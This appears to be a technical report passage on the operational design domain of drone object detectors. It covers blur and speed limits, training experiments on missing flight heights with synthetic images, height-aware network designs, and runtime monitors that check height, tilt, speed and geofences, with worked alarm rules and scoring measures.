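Braking adds a much longer distance. A multirotor brakes by leaning back, and a 10° lean slows it by about 1.7 m/s each second. Ignoring air resistance, it needs 29 m to stop from 10 m/s and 7 m from 5 m/s. Braking harder takes a steeper lean. If the camera is fixed to the airframe, as DLR's was, this tilts it past the 10° limit, and the detector can no longer be relied on during the stop.

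### Which quantity to limit

A monitor should limit both estimated blur and speed, because a sharp image can still arrive too late. The speed limit should depend on the image rate, the processing delay and the braking distance. The blur limit should account for speed, height and rotation, which the autopilot already supplies, and exposure time, which the monitor needs from the camera.

Suppose the drone flies at 10 m/s and a height of 20 m while pitching at 10° per second. With the example camera and an exposure of 1/500 s, forward motion and rotation together cause at most 1.5 pixels of blur. At 1/125 s they cause up to 6 pixels, the blur length that reduced recall on SARD by about 10 percentage points. Speed, height and tilt can all be within DLR's limits in both cases. One pixel of blur would be a cautious initial limit until tests on people of the expected size justify a higher one.

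The estimate leaves out vibration and a dirty lens, so it is worth measuring image sharpness as well. *Overcome the Fear Of Missing Out* (2023) instead describes a drone that slows down when its network becomes less certain, which happens as blur increases. That network labels every part of a field as crop, weed or background, so the software can always measure the certainty of its output. A detector that misses a person may produce no box at all, and the software then has no certainty to measure for that person.

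A flight test could show whether limiting blur is enough to protect image quality. A drone with a stabilised camera would fly the same route at 5 m/s with a 1/250 s exposure and at 10 m/s with a 1/500 s exposure, in light bright enough for both, so the smear would be 2 cm each time. If recall per image is the same on repeated flights, the detector doesn't need a separate speed limit for image quality, and the drone can fly faster whenever the light allows a shorter exposure.

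## Training experiments on missing heights and known flight conditions

A detector can perform poorly above a certain height because all its training images were taken from lower down, or because people appear too small from that height for any detector to find. Adding training images from the missing heights can raise the height limit in the first case but not the second. Researchers can investigate the cause by leaving some heights out of the training set and then testing the detector at those heights.

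### Training without the upper heights

Rüter and colleagues did this with PeopleOnGrass, a collection of 2,900 drone images with 13,713 labelled people, mostly on grass. Kiefer, Messmer and Zell (2021) introduced the collection in *Diminishing Domain Bias by Leveraging Domain Labels in Object Detection on UAVs*. It covers heights from 4 to 103 m and camera tilts from 0° to 90°, with both recorded for every image.

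DLR's team acted as if no real training images existed above 70 m. Of the 1,924 images from below that height, they used 1,154 for training, 385 to decide when to stop training, and 385 for testing. A second test set had 588 real images from 70 to 103 m, all with a tilt of at most 20°. The detector, Faster R-CNN, processed 800 by 800 pixel crops of the full-size images, so people appeared at full resolution. The team trained each version three times and averaged the results to reduce the effect of randomness in training.

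The detector's AP50 was 0.56 on the test images from below 70 m and 0.27 on those from above. Rüter and colleagues then tried to fill the gap with synthetic images. EASA sorts these into three classes. The team made images of all three, including 2,800 rescaled and 2,800 pasted ones:

- **Rescaled (class 1):** basic changes to real images, such as shrinking or brightening them. The team shrank images from below 70 m until the people were as small as in the real images from above 70 m, and joined up to four pieces into one picture.
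- **Pasted (class 2):** new combinations of real images. The team cut 52 people out of other aerial photographs, rotated and flipped them, and pasted them onto new backgrounds.
- **Rendered (class 3):** images made mostly or entirely by computer. The team placed virtual people in a game engine's landscape and took pictures from 70 to 103 m.

They added between 115 and about 1,730 synthetic images to the real training set, which gave these ranges of AP50:

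| Training images | Tested at 70 to 103 m | Tested below 70 m |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Real and rescaled | 0.38 to 0.44 | 0.56 to 0.58 |
| Real and pasted | 0.24 to 0.29 | 0.54 to 0.56 |
| Real and rendered | 0.25 to 0.28 | 0.53 to 0.57 |

Only the rescaled images helped much, and 115 of them raised AP50 from 0.27 to 0.39. Ten times as many also gave 0.39, and fifteen times as many gave 0.44. Rüter and colleagues suggest that even more might help, but a single increase after four nearly equal scores is weak evidence of a trend.

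### Why the order changed on other images

The team also trained detectors on synthetic images alone and tested them on 60 image pieces from HERIDAL, the collection of mountain search photographs. They chose pieces in which people appeared about as small as in the test images from above 70 m. This time, training on the pasted images gave the highest AP50, 0.30, followed by the rendered images at 0.26 and the rescaled ones at 0.15. A detector trained only on the real images from below 70 m scored 0.05.

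Rüter and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the training images resemble the test images. All of PeopleOnGrass comes from the same grassy park, so a shrunken image from 40 m looks much like a real one from 80 m. The detector may also have learned where in the park people tend to stand. That doesn't help in forests and mountains, where training on the more varied pasted and rendered images works better.

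The pasted images also had an advantage in this test because some of their backgrounds came from HERIDAL. The rendered images lacked this advantage and still did much better than the rescaled ones, so variety probably matters too.

Poor results with rendered images may also depend on the network. In *Training Deep Learning Models on Synthetic Images*, Rüter (2026) evaluated more than 1,700 variations of networks trained on game-engine images. The backbone strongly affected how well the networks worked on real images, and varying the colours during training improved them significantly. The PeopleOnGrass experiment used only one backbone. Rendered images did help in *Archangel*, where Shen and colleagues started with a detector trained only on everyday photographs, which therefore had more room to improve.

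### Two causes of one drop

Missing heights in the training data and the smaller size of people in the images could both contribute to the drop from 0.56 to 0.27. Training on rescaled images partly separates the two. Shrinking an image adds no detail, so the 0.17 points it recovered were lost because of a gap in the training data, not because the people were too small to detect. That is more than half of the 0.29-point drop, or about two-fifths if the score after training on rescaled images is taken as the more typical 0.39. Extra training in general is unlikely to explain the gain, because the same images barely changed the score below 70 m.

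The rest of the drop could have several causes. One may be camera tilt. The test images from above 70 m look nearly straight down, while those from below 70 m include every tilt and so show many people from the side, with visible legs and torsos. Rüter and colleagues could check the effect of tilt without retraining by scoring their detector only on the lower images with a tilt of up to 20°. The images are also video frames. If neighbouring frames ended up in both the training set and the lower test set, the score of 0.56 is too high and the drop looks larger than it is.

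Separating the two main causes would require training a second detector on images from all heights and testing both detectors on the same images from above 70 m. The difference between their scores would show the effect of the missing heights. Any remaining gap between the second detector's scores at low and high altitude, at the same tilt, would show how much harder the high-altitude images are.

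Rizzoli, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *SynDrone*, made a comparison of this kind in a simulator. They recorded images along the same routes through eight virtual towns from 20, 50 and 80 m, and trained one network on each height and one on all three. The networks assign every pixel to one of 28 classes, such as road or car, instead of drawing boxes. The score is the IoU between predicted and true areas, averaged over the classes, in percent:

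| Trained at | Tested at 20 m | Tested at 50 m | Tested at 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 65.1 | 46.0 | 28.1 |
| 50 m | 41.3 | 61.4 | 52.5 |
| 80 m | 25.8 | 51.8 | 57.9 |
| All three heights | 63.0 | 60.6 | 56.2 |

The network trained at 20 m scores 37 points lower at 80 m than at 20 m. A network trained at 80 m scores 57.9 at 80 m, so harder images account for only about 7 of the 37 points, and the lack of training images from that height accounts for the other 30. Leaving out 20 m images lowers performance as much. The network trained at 80 m scores only 25.8 at 20 m, although the other networks' scores indicate that these images are easier.

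These numbers don't transfer to DLR's detector. The simulated camera's tilt changed with height, from 60° at 20 m to 30° at 50 m and 0° at 80 m, so the 30-point drop reflects a missing camera angle as well as a missing height. Also, many of the 28 classes are large things like roads and buildings, which are still easy to see from 80 m. For people, size may account for a larger share of the drop.

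CODrone would allow the same test with real images and boxes, because Ye and colleagues photographed from three heights at each of two tilts. Researchers could train a separate detector on each of the six viewpoints, using the same number of images for each, and test every detector on all six. Comparing heights at a fixed tilt would separate the effect of missing heights from that of missing angles. Shen and colleagues recorded the drone's position in finer steps, so their images could show how far from its training heights a detector can be used before it begins to fail.

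One result on PeopleOnGrass hints that people above 70 m are not especially hard to detect. When Kiefer and colleagues trained a small detector, EfficientDet-D0, on images from all heights, its AP50 was 82.0 out of 100 overall and 82.9 when averaged over height bands. If it had failed in the upper bands, the average over bands would probably have been lower. But they used a different detector and split the images differently into training and test sets, so this result can't replace the missing comparison.

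### A network with separate parts for each height

A detector can use a drone's height and camera angle readings. Kiefer and colleagues first train an ordinary network on all the images. They then freeze its early layers, which respond to simple patterns, such as edges, that look much the same at every height. They copy the later layers once for each height band and train each copy further on images from its own band. In flight, the height reading determines which copy processes the image. Only one copy runs at a time, so the detector is as fast as the ordinary network, but it needs more memory.

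These are some of the results, with AP50 for VisDrone and PeopleOnGrass. For UAVDT, the vehicle collection by Du and colleagues, the score is the stricter AP70:

| Images | Separate parts for | Ordinary network | With separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisDrone | three height bands | 48.6 | 49.9 |
| VisDrone | view from above, other views | 48.6 | 49.4 |
| UAVDT | three height bands | 49.4 | 49.4 |
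| UAVDT | view from above, other views | 49.4 | 50.4 |
| PeopleOnGrass | three height bands | 82.0 | 86.2 |
| PeopleOnGrass | six height bands | 82.0 | 87.9 |

The gains are small on the two large collections and bigger on PeopleOnGrass, which has exact heights and a simpler scene. Separate parts can make better use of existing images, but the gains depend on having training images for each band. Only about 1% of the UAVDT training images come from the highest band, and AP there stayed at 24.1. On VisDrone, copying the whole network without any shared layers lowered AP50 in the highest band from 36.0 to 35.5, probably because the copy had too few images to learn from.

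One gain was much larger than the others, with AP70 rising from 17.1 to 38.1 for EfficientDet-D0 on UAVDT. Kiefer and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's uneven mix of heights. But the larger detector in the table was trained on the same mix and gained nothing overall, so the small detector's starting score may have been unusually low for some other reason.

Selecting a part by height also makes the detector dependent on the height reading. If a drone measures its height from the take-off point and then flies over a hill, it may use the part trained for 70 m when the ground is 40 m below. An ODD monitor that relies on the same reading would not detect the error. Kiefer and colleagues suggest softer boundaries between bands, which would help with small errors near a boundary but not with an error of 30 m.

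Other designs use flight information without separate parts. In *Small or Far Away?* (2021), a detector for animals in aerial images combines the recorded altitude with the image features just before it predicts the boxes. Chen and colleagues prompt their network with a description of the conditions, but train it to run without one as well. Such a design could keep a detector working when the height sensor fails, but a developer would have to test it both with and without the prompt.

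### Removing traces of height

The opposite approach is to train the network to ignore height. Wu, Suresh and colleagues (2019), in *Delving into Robust Object Detection from Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, add a second network that tries to work out the drone's height from the detector's internal features. The detector's early layers learn to make

detection error − γ · height-guessing error

as small as possible. They therefore have to keep what is useful for finding vehicles and discard what reveals the height. The factor γ sets how much this second goal counts. The guessing network keeps training too, so that it remains a strong opponent. This is called adversarial training, and the same method can remove traces of the camera's view or of day and night. The drone needs no height reading in flight, because only the training uses it.

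On UAVDT, Wu and colleagues measured these AP70 scores:

| Traces removed | Low | Medium | High | All heights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 49.7 | 18.7 | 45.6 |
| Height | 66.4 | 53.0 | 15.7 | 45.9 |
| Height, view and time of day | 74.8 | 56.2 | 20.6 | 47.9 |

Removing height alone made the detector worse at high altitude, where it was already weakest, at all four tested values of γ. Removing all three traces improved every height band. However, only two of the seven tested combinations beat the ordinary detector at high altitude, and with so few training images from that altitude, this result may be largely due to chance. Height may also be useful information. A patch 20 pixels long could be a car from 80 m but not from 10 m, and a network that ignores height can't make this distinction.

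*Boost UAV-based Ojbect Detection via Scale-Invariant Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Learning* describes a related method that splits the features for small objects into two halves. One half is trained to estimate the height and the other to be unrelated to it, and the detector uses only the second half to find small objects. With the YOLOv7 detector, this raised AP50 from 81.0 to 90.0 on State-Air, a new dataset of 2,864 images taken from 5 to 75 m, and from 34.6 to 36.9 on an older dataset. Using both halves gave 83.6 on State-Air. The paper does not break down the results by height, so the gain could come mostly from heights at which the detector already worked well.

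Neither team tested its detector at heights absent from its training data. Their methods may improve a detector inside its ODD, but their experiments do not yet support extending the ODD beyond the training data.

### Adapting the image or the network's size

Software can also use the height to resize the image before the detector processes it. Venkat and Anjali proposed something similar without testing it, and *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* reports a test on images of swimmers and boats. In one version, the software shrinks a 3840-pixel-wide image to 640 pixels if it was taken at 30 m or below, and to 2688 pixels if it was taken at 120 to 150 m, with three steps in between. It then cuts the resized image into tiles of 640 by 640 pixels.

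With the 65° lens given for that camera, each pixel then covers about 3 to 7 cm of ground at heights from 30 to 150 m. The detector therefore has to handle objects that vary about twofold in size instead of fivefold. Images from low heights also need fewer tiles, which helps because objects pass through a low drone's view faster.

| Method | AP50 | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image shrunk to 640 pixels | 0.35 | 7.0 |
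| Full-resolution tiles | 0.62 | 0.6 |
| Resized by height, then tiled | 0.52 | 1.9 |

Resizing by height is three times as fast as tiling at full resolution, but its AP50 is 10 points lower. It scores higher on small objects, 0.47 compared with 0.42, but the two scores probably don't cover the same objects, because shrinking the images turns many medium-sized objects into small ones.

The network can also be smaller at low heights. In *Design Exploration of CNN Parameters for Multi-Altitude UAV Object Detection*, Piponidis and Theocharides trained a small car detector with 42 combinations of image size and network width (the number of features each layer computes), both for five height bands between 50 and 500 m and for all heights together. Small images and narrow networks were enough at low heights, while the upper bands needed larger images and wider networks.

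A network trained on all heights did better than the networks for the upper bands. Piponidis and Theocharides attribute this to the easier, low-altitude images in its training set. If they tested each network on images from its own heights, the all-heights network also had an easier test set, and the comparison is weak evidence of which network a drone should use at 400 m. They have not yet built a detector that changes size in flight, and they warn that switching between networks could cause delays.

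*Expert Switching for Robust AAV Landing* (Tasnim, Rasul and colleagues, 2025) avoids this delay by running two detectors all the time, one for distant helipads and one for near ones. The software needs no height reading because it picks the box whose centre is closer to the centre of the image. In simulated landings, this gave more accurate touchdowns than a single detector. Near the height where both detectors work about equally well, the choice can flip from one image to the next, so the software averages the last five boxes.

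This rule works for a helipad because the aircraft is steering towards it, but it would not work for people, who can be anywhere in the picture. Even for a helipad, the rule would rank a false box at the centre above a correct one near the edge. *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026) reports that detectors for aerial and satellite images also often split the work between parts specialised for objects of different sizes or orientations.

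### Widening the ODD or guarding a narrow one

A developer whose detector fails outside its ODD can extend the ODD with more training, or keep it narrow and make sure the aircraft uses the detector only inside it. Extending it also requires more testing. Suppose a developer divides height into bands of 10 m, speed into bands of 2.5 m/s and tilt into bands of 5°, and tests every combination. DLR's ODD of 20 to 50 m, up to 10 m/s and up to 10° has 24 combinations. Extending it to everything the aircraft may do, up to 100 m, 15 m/s and 45°, would raise the number to 540. Adding night flights would double that to 1,080.

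Synthetic images reduce the need for real training images, but the developer still has to show that the detector works on real ones. Rüter and colleagues could measure the benefit of their rescaled images only because they had 588 real images from above 70 m. A developer without such images would have to fly above 70 m to collect some for testing, and could then use part of them for training.

The score in the extended part of the ODD may also remain lower. With the rescaled images, DLR's detector scored 0.44 above 70 m and 0.56 below. A single score for the whole ODD could hide such a difference. Kiefer and colleagues give an example in which a detector has an AP of only 0.1 under one set of conditions and a perfect score under another. If less than a quarter of the test images come from the bad conditions, its overall AP can exceed 0.8. They propose giving each set of conditions equal weight,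 but for a safety case it would be better to require a minimum score in each.

Some limits are much easier to extend than others. Shrinking real images imitates a greater height, and software can add the blur of a higher speed. Enlarging images imitates a lower height much less well, because they lack the detail a closer camera would record. Resizing can't imitate a larger tilt, since a picture taken from above doesn't show a person's front or legs. For lower heights and larger tilts, a developer needs real flights, or rendered images that work better than DLR's did.

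Networks can generalize less well to new places than to new heights. In Rizzoli and colleagues' simulations, networks trained in a single town scored between 49 and 64 in that town, but none scored above 28 in any other. Each was trained on about an eighth of the images, which may explain part of the drop. If a drone always lands at the same few vertiports, limiting the ODD to those places avoids this problem and barely restricts the drone's use.

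Developers can use different strategies for different conditions. *LARD 2.0* (2026), an image dataset for detecting runways from approaching aircraft, narrowed the range of approach paths in its ODD because the earlier range included unrealistic landings. It also extended the ODD to airports with several runways.

An aircraft can also adjust its flight to suit a narrow ODD. *Alt-UAV* (2026) describes a search drone that climbs only as high as it must to see enough of the area, because recognition gets worse with height. When it finds a possible target, it flies to a position with a clear line of sight, within set limits on distance and viewing angle, and takes another picture. It lands only if the closer picture confirms the target. This takes time and energy, but the recognition software doesn't have to work from everywhere the drone can fly.

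Extending the ODD upwards would bring little benefit for DLR's landing task, because the aircraft passes through the range from 50 to 20 m on every descent. Extending it below 20 m would be more useful, since it would cover the last part of the descent. It would also be harder, because shrunken images would not help and DLR would have to collect real images from close to the ground.

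## Monitoring the flight state

A flight-state monitor compares the drone's height, speed, attitude (pitch and roll) and position with the ODD's limits several times a second. Its rules are a few lines of arithmetic, so engineers can test them far more thoroughly than a neural network. Connecting a written limit such as "20 to 50 m" to the numbers an autopilot produces is harder.

### From a written limit to a trigger

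Torens and colleagues built a chain of tools for this. It starts with the Operational Domain Modelling Environment (ODME), a program in which an engineer arranges everything relevant to an operation in a tree. For the landing task, the tree has branches for the environment (such as weather and light), static objects (such as landing pads and buildings) and moving objects (such as the drone itself). Each attribute has a range. The full ranges make up the OD, and the engineer defines an ODD by selecting narrower ranges within them.

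ODME exports the ODD as a YAML file, a text format that both people and programs can read. A script then translates the file into RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. An RTLola specification has input streams, which carry sensor readings, and output streams, which carry values computed from them, such as an average. It also has triggers, which are conditions that send a message when they become true. The script writes one trigger for each bound, so the height limit passes through the chain like this:

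| Stage | Height limit |
|---|---|
| ODME | 20 to 50 m, with warnings below 25 m and above 45 m |
| YAML file | Four numbers: 20, 25, 45 and 50 |
| RTLola | Triggers for `alt < 200`, `alt < 205`, `alt > 225` and `alt > 230` |

The numbers in the last row are 180 higher because the autopilot's log gives altitude above sea level, and the airfield is at about 180 m. An engineer has to supply this offset, find which column of which log file holds each parameter, and convert the logged altitude from millimetres to metres. Without the conversion, a drone 40 m above the airfield would have a reading of 220,000, and the upper trigger would fire throughout the flight.

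Choosing a slightly wrong column is harder to notice. For pitch and roll, Torens and colleagues point to a log file of attitude setpoints, which are the autopilot's target angles. In a gust, the drone's actual angles can be quite different.

Common formats could remove some of this manual work. ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, publishes OpenODD, which specifies how to write an ODD in machine-readable formats such as YAML. In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta (2025) describe a newer version of DLR's tools that exports to OpenODD. They also plan to run the monitor during simulations at the edges of the ODD and use the results to refine the limits.

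### Checks on recorded flights

Torens and colleagues tried the generated monitors on logs from two tasks. On a log from the drone flights, the monitor reported that the drone had broken the altitude limit. This is a weak test, because every flight passes below 20 m on take-off and landing.

In the other task, which was simulated, a Boeing 737 had to detect other aircraft to avoid mid-air collisions. Its ODD was 10,000 to 15,000 feet, 300 to 430 miles per hour, and pitch and roll within ±10°. The aircraft started inside these limits, and a script then changed the autopilot's targets to push it out. The team confirmed that the monitor worked using simulator logs of the aircraft's state, recorded every 200 ms. They give no false-alarm rate or delay for either task, so the checks show that the translation preserves the limits, but not how reliable the monitor would be in flight.

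Tests on logs also miss timing problems, such as sensors that report at different rates. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, tested RTLola monitors with Volocopter, a German maker of electric multirotor aircraft, in four stages: recorded logs, a simulated aircraft, the real onboard hardware with simulated or replayed data, and flights. Most timing effects did not appear until the second stage. They recommend keeping the rules unchanged after the first stage and adapting only the software that feeds them data, because changing the rules would invalidate the earlier tests.

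### Height readings

DLR's drone also ran an RTLola monitor in flight. Torens and colleagues calculated the drone's height above ground by taking its altitude from satellite navigation and subtracting the ground elevation shown on a terrain map. This avoids the error that sloping ground causes when height is measured from the take-off point, but it introduces other errors.

The drone's altitude and the map's elevations must use the same zero level. Satellite receivers natively measure altitude from an ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, while many maps use sea level. In central Germany these differ by more than 40 m. If an engineer subtracted a sea-level elevation from an ellipsoid altitude, a drone 5 m above the ground would appear to be more than 45 m above it, well inside the ODD. DLR's logs contain both altitudes in separate columns, so a single wrong entry in the column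 mapping would cause this error.

A map of the bare ground also leaves out buildings. If the drone were 5 m above a landing pad on a 15 m high roof, the monitor would report a height of 20 m. On slopes, an error in horizontal position also causes an error in height. On a gradient of one in five, a 5 m position error along the slope changes the height by 1 m.

Even with a perfect map, the satellite altitude can be off by several metres. According to *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026), most tools for monitoring data streams do not account for such errors, so their verdicts may seem more certain than they are. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) presents RLola, an extension that does account for them. It splits each sensor's error into a fixed but unknown offset and a random part that changes with every reading.

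Suppose the offset is at most 3 m and the random part at most 1 m. A reading of 48 m then means that the drone is between 44 and 52 m, and a quarter of this range lies above the 50 m limit. In RLola, the engineer sets how large this share must be before the trigger fires. At 65%, the value Finkbeiner and colleagues use in an example with a warehouse robot, the trigger would fire only at readings above 51.2 m, when the drone might already be at 55 m. If any overlap is enough, it would fire at readings above 46 m. This is safer, but applying the same rule at the lower limit leaves only readings from 24 to 46 m usable.

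Treating the two errors separately helps when a monitor compares readings. If the height reading rises from 40 to 46 m, the offset is the same in both readings and cancels out, so the climb is 6 ± 2 m. Calculating the climb from simple error ranges assumes the readings are unrelated and gives 6 ± 8 m, which is too wide to show whether the drone was climbing.

### Tilt and speed readings

A monitor can calculate the camera's tilt from the drone's pitch and roll only if the camera is fixed to the airframe and the calculation includes its mounting angle. On DLR's two flights with the camera tilted by 45°, the drone itself must have flown nearly level, because a multirotor that leans by 45° accelerates hard. A monitor that used only the drone's attitude would have given a tilt close to 0°.

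When the camera is on a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps it steady, the drone may lean by 15° while the camera still points straight down. A monitor that infers camera tilt from the drone's attitude would then raise a false alarm. The monitor therefore needs the gimbal's measured angle rather than its commanded angle, because a jammed gimbal won't move to the commanded angle.

The monitor needs ground speed, because movement over the ground smears the image. DLR's drone logs contain ground speed, but the mapping file in the simulated 737 task links the speed limit to airspeed. Airspeed would be a poor choice for a drone with a camera pointing down. At an airspeed of 8 m/s with a 5 m/s tailwind, the drone moves at 13 m/s over the ground.

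Any of these readings can also stop updating. If the height reading freezes at 40 m, a simple comparison with the limits will still pass, however far the drone climbs. Torens and colleagues point out that the ODD can't be determined when a sensor fails, so the monitor should treat an old reading like one that is out of range.

### Position as a check on background

A drone has no sensor for some conditions in an ODD. DLR's detector works against the plain concrete of an airfield, but no instrument on the drone measures whether the ground below is concrete or grass. However, the drone can measure its position to within a few metres, and the engineers know what the ground looks like there, so they can use a geofence, a virtual boundary on the map, in place of a direct limit on background.

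Torens and colleagues used four overlapping geofences, one around each vertiport, one around the containers and one around the end of the route. The monitor tracked the drone correctly from one to the next. They also drew a narrow corridor around the planned route, with a timer that restarted at each waypoint. The drone left the corridor only when it flew home after finishing the route. The timer showed that it had reached one waypoint late and had never come close enough to the last one.

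A geofence limits the drone's position, but the camera can still capture background outside it. From an altitude of 50 m, the example camera covers a strip 58 m wide, so a drone just inside the boundary photographs the ground up to 29 m beyond it. If the drone also rolls by 10° towards the boundary, that distance increases to 42 m. The boundary should therefore lie at least 42 m inside the area with a familiar background.

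The ground can also change while the map stays the same. Snow, puddles or a row of parked vehicles would give the detector an unfamiliar background. A geofence works best for places that change little and that somebody inspects regularly. This may well be true of vertiports.

### A worked rule

The rule below combines a height of 20 to 50 m, a tilt of up to 10° and a speed limit that rises with height. With an exposure of 1/250 s, the example camera's image blurs by one pixel when the speed in m/s is 0.225 times the height in metres. The speed limit is therefore 4.5 m/s at 20 m and about 11 m/s at 50 m.

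```
twice a second:
    tilt        = arccos(cos(pitch) * cos(roll))
    speed_limit = 0.225 * height

    outside   = height < 20 or height > 50
                or tilt > 10 or speed > speed_limit
    near      = height < 25 or height > 45
                or tilt > 8 or speed > 0.90 * speed_limit
    recovered = height >= 22 and height <= 48
                and tilt <= 9 and speed <= 0.95 * speed_limit

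    if outside: count = count + 1
    else:       count = 0

    if any reading is more than 1 s old:       state = ALARM
    else if count >= 3:                        state = ALARM
    else if state is ALARM and not recovered:  state = ALARM
    else if near:                              state = WARNING
    else:                                      state = OK
```

The alarm requires three readings in a row outside the limits, so the excursion has to last at least a second. To end the alarm, the drone has to come back a little further than the limit itself. Here is the rule applied to a drone that descends at 3 m/s while flying forward, levels off at 27 m and then brakes:

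| Time | Height | Speed | Speed limit | Tilt | State | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 34.5 m | 6.9 m/s | 7.8 m/s | 3° | OK | |
| 0.5 s | 33 m | 6.9 m/s | 7.4 m/s | 12° | WARNING | A gust tilts the drone |
| 1.0 s | 31.5 m | 6.9 m/s | 7.1 m/s | 4° | WARNING | Close to the speed limit |
| 1.5 s | 30 m | 6.9 m/s | 6.8 m/s | 3° | WARNING | Too fast, first reading |
| 2.0 s | 28.5 m | 6.9 m/s | 6.4 m/s | 3° | WARNING | Too fast, second reading |
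| 2.5 s | 27 m | 6.9 m/s | 6.1 m/s | 3° | ALARM | Too fast, third reading |
| 3.0 s | 27 m | 6.5 m/s | 6.1 m/s | 5° | ALARM | Still too fast |
| 3.5 s | 27 m | 6.0 m/s | 6.1 m/s | 6° | ALARM | Within the limit, but above 95% of it |
| 4.0 s | 27 m | 5.6 m/s | 6.1 m/s | 5° | WARNING | Below 95% of the limit |
| 4.5 s | 27 m | 5.2 m/s | 6.1 m/s | 5° | OK | Below 90% of the limit |

The drone exceeds the speed limit without speeding up, because the limit falls as the drone descends. DLR's fixed limit of 10 m/s would have allowed the whole manoeuvre, except during the gust.

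The drone passes the speed limit at a height of 30.7 m, about 1.2 seconds before the alarm. At 15 images a second, the detector processes about 18 images in that time. The aircraft can avoid using those results by discarding the detector's output whenever a reading is outside the limits and applying the one-second delay only to the alarm. DLR's monitor rejects images one by one like this. It also lights a warning lamp and counts the rejected images, both in total and over the last 30 seconds, so the pilot can tell a gust from a lasting problem.

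### Choosing the margins and delays

The recovery threshold prevents chattering, in which the state flips back and forth because a reading hovers around a limit. DLR's third flight would have been prone to this, because the planned height for most of the route was exactly 20 m, the lower limit of the ODD. Readings that scattered by a metre would have crossed the limit repeatedly. With the rule above, three low readings in a row would start an alarm that lasted until the drone climbed to 22 m. This keeps the state steadier, but it also means that nobody should plan a flight right at the limit.

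A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to react. A drone climbing at 3 m/s covers the 5 m between DLR's warning bound and the upper limit in 1.7 seconds. If a pilot needs five seconds, the margin has to be 15 m. With the same margin at the lower limit, a drone with an ODD of 20 to 50 m would have no altitude range in which it could fly without a warning.

Warning by time is often better than warning by distance. Baumeister and colleagues did this for geofences, with a monitor that computes the distance to each edge and estimates the time until the aircraft crosses it. A similar monitor for height would give no warning while a drone hovered at 46 m, but would warn one that was climbing fast through 40 m.

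Monitors often require a condition to last for some time. In *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring*, by Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, a drone gets an alert about another aircraft only if that aircraft is close and has been approaching for five seconds. A monitor can also average its readings, but an average over a long period reacts slowly. If a monitor compared the average height over the last minute with a limit of 50 m, it would raise no alarm for 15 seconds after a drone jumped from 40 to 80 m.

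Waiting for several readings removes random errors but not lasting ones. If 1% of readings were wrongly outside the limits and the errors were independent, three in a row would occur about once in a million readings, or once in six days of flying at two readings a second. But an altitude from satellite positioning may stay 3 m too high for minutes, making all three readings wrong. Only a margin or a better sensor helps against such lasting errors.

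### When limits depend on each other

Each of DLR's generated triggers compares one reading with a fixed number, so together they allow any combination of individually permitted values. RTLola can just as easily express the speed limit that rises with height, as a trigger for `speed > 0.225 * height`, but someone has to include that relationship in the ODD first.

The speed limit rises with height, so a box with one top speed for all heights is a poor substitute. If that top speed is 11.25 m/s, the limit at 50 m, 30% of the combinations of height and speed in the box cause more than one pixel of blur. If it is 4.5 m/s, the limit at 20 m, every combination in the box is acceptable, but the box covers only 57% of the combinations the drone could safely use. Separate limits on pitch and roll have a similar flaw. If each is limited to ±10°, about a fifth of the permitted combinations tilt the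 camera by more than 10° overall.

These relationships follow from geometry, so an engineer can write them down. Others may be known only from data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build the ODD directly from recorded states, such as combinations of altitude and speed. Around each recorded state *i* they place a bell-shaped function *a*ᵢ, which is 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. The affinity of a new state is

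affinity = 1 − (1 − a₁) · (1 − a₂) · … · (1 − aₙ)

and the state counts as inside the ODD if its affinity is above a threshold. Because affinity falls gradually, it can also provide graded warnings.

One test of the affinity method used a system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions, with a region cut out of its permitted states. The tightest convex shape (one without dents or holes) around the remaining data wrongly accepted 55% of test points from the excluded region. A box around the same data contains that shape, so it would accept at least as many. The affinity method accepted 4%, and 0.6% once it also had examples of excluded states.

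The method rejects many good states in exchange. On two collision-avoidance systems with known ODDs, it rejected 41% and 54% of the test points inside the ODD, because the recorded data left large parts of each ODD empty. It also shows only where data exist, so if a drone has often flown too fast near the ground, those flights will enlarge the estimated ODD unless someone marks them as excluded. The one-line formula works better for height and speed, while recorded data are more useful for relationships nobody can derive.

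### Scoring a monitor

Four measures describe how well a monitor detects that the aircraft has left its limits. Missed exits are the times the aircraft leaves its limits without an alarm, and false alarms are alarms raised while it is within them. Delay is the time from the exit to the alarm, and availability is the share of flight time in which the detector may be used. Counting exits is better than counting readings. If a drone spends a minute outside its limits and the alarm comes after 5 seconds, the monitor is right for 92% of the readings in that minute, but a drone descending at 3 m/s loses 15 m of height before the alarm.

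To measure how often the monitor misses an exit from the operational design domain, engineers need a reference that doesn't share the monitor's errors. A height computed from the same satellite receiver and map would match the monitor's height even when both were wrong. A downward-facing laser rangefinder would be a better reference.

A monitor can do well on all of these measures and still be of little use if the limits are in the wrong place. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, therefore scored a monitor by the detector's errors. Their detector finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD limits the aircraft's position to a cone around the normal approach path, and also limits its pitch, roll and heading. They trained the detector only on images from inside these limits and tested it on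 2,212 synthetic images of other runways. An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway, placed the box poorly or raised a false alarm:

| | Outside the limits (rejected) | Inside the limits (accepted) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector wrong | 4.6% of images | 15.6% |
| Detector right | 15.9% | 63.9% |

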